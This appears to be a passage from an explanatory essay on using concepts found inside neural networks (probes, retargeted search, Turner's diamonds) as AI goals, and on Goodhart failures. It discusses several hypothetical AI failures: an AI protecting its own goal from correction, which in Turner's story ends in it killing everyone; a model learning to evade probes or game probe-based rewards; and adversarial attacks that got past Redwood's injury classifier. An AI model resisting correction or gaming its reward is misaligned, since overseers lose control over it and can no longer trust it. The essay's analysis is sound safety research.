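Here h is the list of activations, w is the direction and b is a constant. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1, 1, 2) and b is 0, the reading is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Real lists have thousands of entries. The network and input fix the reading, just as the rules of chess fix the value of a position, but people care about the reading only because it is high when, say, a patient is ill. A goal defined by such a reading would therefore be a mathematical object that people value because it tracks something in the world. Evidence that different systems share concepts makes it more likely that a suitable direction exists, but somebody still has to find it and connect it to what the AI does.

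### Finding a direction and checking it

The simplest method is a probe, a small program that learns to predict a label from a network's activations. To find a direction for injury, researchers could collect a thousand passages in which somebody gets hurt and a thousand in which nobody does, record the activations for each, and adjust w and b until the readings separate the two groups. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction is active to work out what it might stand for.

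*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) describes several checks on a probe. The probe should work on examples it hasn't seen, and it should be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely to be false really are false. If the probe passes, the network contains information about the concept. To show that the network also uses this information, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether its behaviour changes.

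Skipping this last check can mislead. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined two reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Using about 695 pairs of answers per model, Nadaf compared how much parts of the network appeared to contribute to the score with how much intervening on those parts affected it. The rank correlation was −0.03 in one model and −0.26 in the other, so the parts that appeared to contribute more did not tend to have larger effects. This is a good reason not to trust a reading that nobody has tested by intervention, although the study did not look at probes for concepts.

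The hospital AI's designers would also have to include patients with inaccurate charts among the examples, because otherwise a probe for "healthy" may detect what the chart says instead of whether the patient is healthy.

Once researchers have a direction, they can use its reading as a reward in training. If a fixed network takes the reading from a text, the reward is a mathematical function of that text, much as it is with the laboratory's proof-checking program. In both cases, a text can score well because of a fault in the function. Alternatively, the AI can predict the results of its plans and choose the plan whose predicted result gets the highest reading. This is Hibbard's model-based utility, with a learned direction in place of a hand-written description.

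### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes the most ambitious version of the second use. It assumes that a trained AI contains both a concept of whatever people want it to pursue and a general search process, like a route planner that works for any destination. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search, which Wentworth calls "just retarget the search". Retargeting the search would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained on one objective ends up pursuing another.

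Wentworth thinks people would probably have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts and reset it repeatedly during training, so that the AI doesn't become dangerous before they intervene. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to find than "human values". He says the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the AI may have only very fuzzy concepts for what we care about.

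One commenter on the post doubted that trained systems would have such a search process. No computer can compare 10^100 plans, so a capable system has to rely on shortcuts that suggest a few good ones. If it considers only ten plans, most of its intelligence lies in whatever suggested those ten, and changing how it picks among them achieves little. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts work for any goal. To find a way through a maze, for example, you can first ignore the walls and head in roughly the right direction, wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people are retargetable. A colleague of his, asked to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and to ship books abroad by Christmas, worked out how to do both.

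Another reader gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. One could in principle retarget its search to maximise the number of pawns, but its shortcuts for judging a position and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning, so the retargeted program would be much weaker. An AI retargeted to human values might likewise lose to competitors that still pursue the goals they were trained for. Wentworth replied that systems this specialised wouldn't be general enough to be very dangerous.

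Language models have made part of Wentworth's case more plausible, because they take on almost any task a user describes. This shows that instructions can redirect them, but not that they store a goal in one place where somebody could replace it.

### Turner's diamonds

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has described how training alone might turn an existing concept into a goal, using the example of diamonds. He starts with a network that has learned about the world from images and text, and has learned to control a robot by imitating people. Trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs. Each update strengthens the computations that led to the reward. The network's concept of diamond already separates the rewarded cases from the others, so Turner expects the easiest change to be something like "if there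 is a diamond nearby, approach it".

The robot then gets harder tasks, such as solving mazes and winning chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. Turner expects planning to develop around the diamond concept, which was there first. In his story, the AI eventually understands its own training well enough to protect its interest in diamonds from further changes. It also kills everyone, which Turner allows because he is testing only whether trainers can produce a chosen goal. Nobody has to define a diamond, since the AI seeks things like the diamonds it has seen.

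Nate Soares of MIRI objected that this would produce goals that are only close to the intended one. According to *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, the AI might come to care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds rather than there being diamonds. Turner asked why it should be "rather than" and not "in addition to". He agreed that the right goal may fail to form, but considered this a research question, not a fatal flaw. Another critic pointed out that people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards, and that training will also reinforce any mistake that is easy to describe in the AI's own concepts.

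Whether extra goals matter depends on how hard the AI optimises. A robot whose objective rewards both diamonds and glitter will still fetch diamonds. If it can remake a planet, it may find that getting glitter from glass takes fewer resources, and the amount of diamond it makes then depends on how its objective weighs diamond against glitter.

Turner also responds to the worry that the AI would look for something that merely triggers its concept of diamond. He expects the AI to judge such a plan by its current concept and reject it, just as the agent in the lamp example gained nothing by editing its belief. This is a good reply to the worry about deliberate tricks, but as Turner recognises, an AI can also exploit errors by accident when it chooses the plan that looks best.

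### Why choosing the best plan also selects errors

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The simplest version needs no deception. Suppose each plan has a true value V, and the concept's reading gives it a score

S = V + ε

where ε is an error that is independent of V. Let both be normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. If a plan scores s, its expected value is

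E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε)) = s / 2

The result also follows from symmetry. V and the error ε have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any high score. If the error had only a quarter of the variance of V, the expected value of V would be 80% of the score.

With normal errors, the highest-scoring plan tends to be worse than its score suggests, but searching more plans still helps. The problem is worse if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. A normal variable exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations about once in 10^23 cases. Suppose instead that an error exceeds x with probability 1/(2x²), for any x of at least 1, and that negative errors are equally common. One plan in 200 then has an error above 10, and one in 20,000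 has an error above 100. The table shows the results when an AI picks the highest-scoring plan and V has a variance of 1.

| Plans compared | Top score, normal errors | Value of the chosen plan, normal errors | Value of the chosen plan, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | about 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | about 0.004 |

In the last column, the wider search gives the worse result. Among a million plans, the largest error is usually several hundred, while hardly any plan has a true value above 5. So the AI picks the plan with the largest error, and that plan's true value is almost the same as a random plan's.

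Whether a learned concept can serve as an objective depends on how large its rare mistakes are, which average accuracy doesn't measure. A probe that is right 99.9% of the time may still give its highest score to an input that clearly doesn't fit the concept.

### Redwood's injury classifier

The research organisation Redwood Research tried to eliminate such mistakes for one simple concept. It took a language model that continued fan fiction and trained a second network to recognise and filter out continuations in which somebody gets injured (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). It originally hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced such a continuation.

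The researchers trained the first version on 166,210 labelled snippets, each with three sentences of a story and a possible fourth. They then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote snippets describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased those snippets. In the third, contractors used a tool that suggested replacement words to lower the classifier's score. After each round, the researchers trained a new version on the mistakes they had found, keeping the total number of snippets the same.

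| Test | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a missed injury, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier already performed extremely well on ordinary text, partly because the researchers set it to reject anything even slightly suspicious. It rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this barely reduced the quality of the stories. Contractors with the tool still found a mistake in less than half an hour on average. The remaining mistakes were somewhat milder on average, though the researchers could construct more blatant ones than the contractors did.

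*Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes violent passages that a classifier missed. In one, a gentle scene in a garden leads to "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by text that reads like an advertisement for patrol boats. The classifier gave this a 0.1% chance of being violent. In another, a crate will crush a character's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and the timer runs out. The classifier may have failed to detect the implied injury. A filter can also select odd text when nobody is trying to fool it. In a batch of continuations of a scene with a nuclear bomb, the only one that passed was an author's note telling readers that this was the writer's first story.

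The classifier was small even for 2022, with about 300 million parameters, and current models would understand the timer. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but still have a similar problem, since they too fail to understand some things that people understand. The experiment shows that we can learn little from ordinary tests about how any objective built on a learned concept will handle the cases that a determined search will find.

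### Rewards read from inside a model

Researchers have since begun to train language models on readings from activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions several attempts, including one that uses sparse autoencoders, but notes that nobody had identified how models organise this information.

In one of the most detailed experiments, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire set out to make a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, state fewer falsehoods. They had it answer questions about law, biology, history and other subjects, and a larger model with web search checked each claim. They then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe located claims, another estimated whether each was false, and two more estimated whether Gemma had properly retracted or corrected it.

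During training, Gemma had to reconsider each claim that the probes flagged, then keep, retract or correct it. Its reward was the relevant probe's reading multiplied by ratings for whether the response was readable and on topic. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using the larger model to judge every response would have cost about $344,000.

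The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. Retracting and correcting claims directly removed another 13 points. The remaining 35 points came from leaving the corrections in the answer while Gemma wrote the rest, which made the rest more accurate. Even without training, Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims when it used the same probes and its own corrections were left in the text.

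The training could have rewarded several tricks. Gemma might have learned to make fewer claims, but its ordinary answers averaged 63.6 claims before training and 63.4 after. It might also have learned to change its activations so that the probes gave high readings for bad corrections. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by running a frozen copy of the original model on the trained model's text and taking the reward from the copy's activations. The trained model could still have learned to write bad corrections that produced high readings in the frozen copy, but learning to write good ones was apparently easier.

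The researchers also tested selection directly by having the original Gemma write up to 256 responses to each false claim and using the probes to help choose among them. The share of claims it retracted or corrected kept rising up to 256, so over this range the errors weren't heavy-tailed enough to spoil the choice. But a capable optimiser could search far more than 256 responses, and Prasad and colleagues say further training could plausibly teach a model to evade the probes. They also used the same kind of automatic grading to train the probes and to measure the result. They checked many labels by hand, but a grading mistake that affected both steps would be hard to see in the headline figure.

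### Does this call for a limit on optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. The argument begins with two gaps. First, training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because the network can't represent every function, the data are a finite sample and training stops before it finds the best solution. For example, a vision model may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them. Second, the objective is only a proxy for what the developers want, because nobody can write that down completely.

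Maier and colleagues then draw on recent theorems about the difference between a proxy and the real goal. Optimisation keeps helping if the goal has the heavier tail, but may become useless or even harmful if the difference does. Nobody can measure the difference's tail without a formal statement of the goal, so nobody can predict the point at which optimisation will stop helping. Because capable agents also have instrumental reasons to resist correction, they conclude that passing this point could mean an irreversible loss of control. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the network.

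The two gaps also exist in spam filters, which people have improved for decades. The argument depends on errors having a heavy tail, which Maier and colleagues support less well. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. They expect a heavy tail because human preferences have many aspects and a proxy leaves many of them unconstrained. This makes large errors plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

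How much harm follows depends on whether errors are correlated with damage. If an error is independent of a plan's value, a more valuable plan always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score. Selecting for high scores therefore can't make the average value of the chosen plans worse than picking at random, however heavy the tail of the error distribution is. Optimisation can do worse than random only if the errors are largest for bad plans, which can easily happen. For example, a hospital AI could get excellent readings by sending its sickest patients home, and its ward would look better the more patients it neglected. With capable AIs, a plan that scores well on a faulty measure may also change a great deal, whereas a random plan would usually do little.

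If nobody can locate the breaking point, the proposed limit could be far too strict or already too loose. A limit on training also doesn't stop the finished system from optimising heavily, for example by comparing a million plans. An alternative is to check samples of the results with an expensive but independent method, and to stop optimising when the checked results no longer improve. Prasad and colleagues could do this with claims that a web search can verify. It works less well if the damage appears late or the AI can hide it, which are the cases that worry Maier and colleagues. Their argument is a good reason for caution where mistakes are irreversible, but it doesn't show that heavy optimisation fails by default.

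### Keeping hold of a concept that moves

Orthogonal rejected goals that point to concepts inside a model because an AI's concepts change as it learns. The usual reply is that people can find the concept again by keeping a set of labelled examples, training a new probe on the changed network and resetting the target, as Wentworth suggests doing throughout training. A single labelled example, such as a moment when somebody saw that the lamp was on, would also break the tie in de Blanc's method.

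Prasad and colleagues' results give the reply some support. Their probes were trained on the original Gemma but chose corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations. However, Gemma's additional training was short and narrow, and it didn't give the model a new understanding of the world. Using a frozen copy is another way to avoid the problem of concepts moving, but the copy doesn't learn anything new. If the trained model becomes much more capable, it may write things that the copy misunderstands, as the injury classifier misunderstood the timer.

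Labelled examples also define a concept only for cases that people can judge. If an AI adopts a physics in which several concepts could replace "diamond", those concepts may all apply to the same stones in the examples but differ on whether they apply to anything the AI plans to build. Turner lists a similar case among his open questions. If an AI that thinks of itself as a robot discovers that it is a program running on servers in many places, it is unclear what would happen to its wish to be near diamonds.

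People also need the AI to let them find the concept again. Turner's story relies on the AI protecting its own goal once it is capable enough, which is reassuring only if it has the right goal by then. An AI that cared about glitter would have the same reason to resist correction. So the reply works best for gradual changes in a system that people can still inspect and modify, and helps little with sudden changes in a system they can't.

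### Understanding welfare without caring about it

Even a perfect probe for human welfare would show only that an AI knows how people are doing. A swindler, for example, can be very good at noticing when people are lonely. If researchers changed his sense of a victim's loneliness, his behaviour would change, but that wouldn't prove he wanted to help. To find out what he wanted, they would have to see which outcomes he steers towards, including when he believes nobody is watching.

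The Alex Rider article similarly distinguishes an AI that doesn't know that arsenic kills from one that knows this but learned the wrong category in training. If none of its training examples involved children, an AI could learn not to murder adults without learning not to murder children, even though it knows that children are human. Greater intelligence should fix the missing knowledge, but it doesn't automatically fix the wrong category.

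Gemma shows the gap between knowledge and behaviour in a real system. When the researchers asked it to grade its own corrections, its grades were much less useful than the probes' readings of its activations. Choosing among 256 corrections with the probes gave a good result nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with the grades. The original model therefore didn't use some of its information about which statements were wrong when it wrote or graded them. Training on the readings made it use more of that information, but the 10% reduction in ordinary answers suggests that most of the gap remained.

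Turner's rewards and Wentworth's rewiring, two proposals for closing such a gap, are easier to imagine for diamonds than for welfare. People can see whether a robot has approached a diamond, and they can often find out whether a claim is true by searching the web. Someone training a probe for welfare would have to label cases where people disagree about what is good for them, or where the harm appears only years later. Turner says that replacing human values with diamonds was a real simplification.
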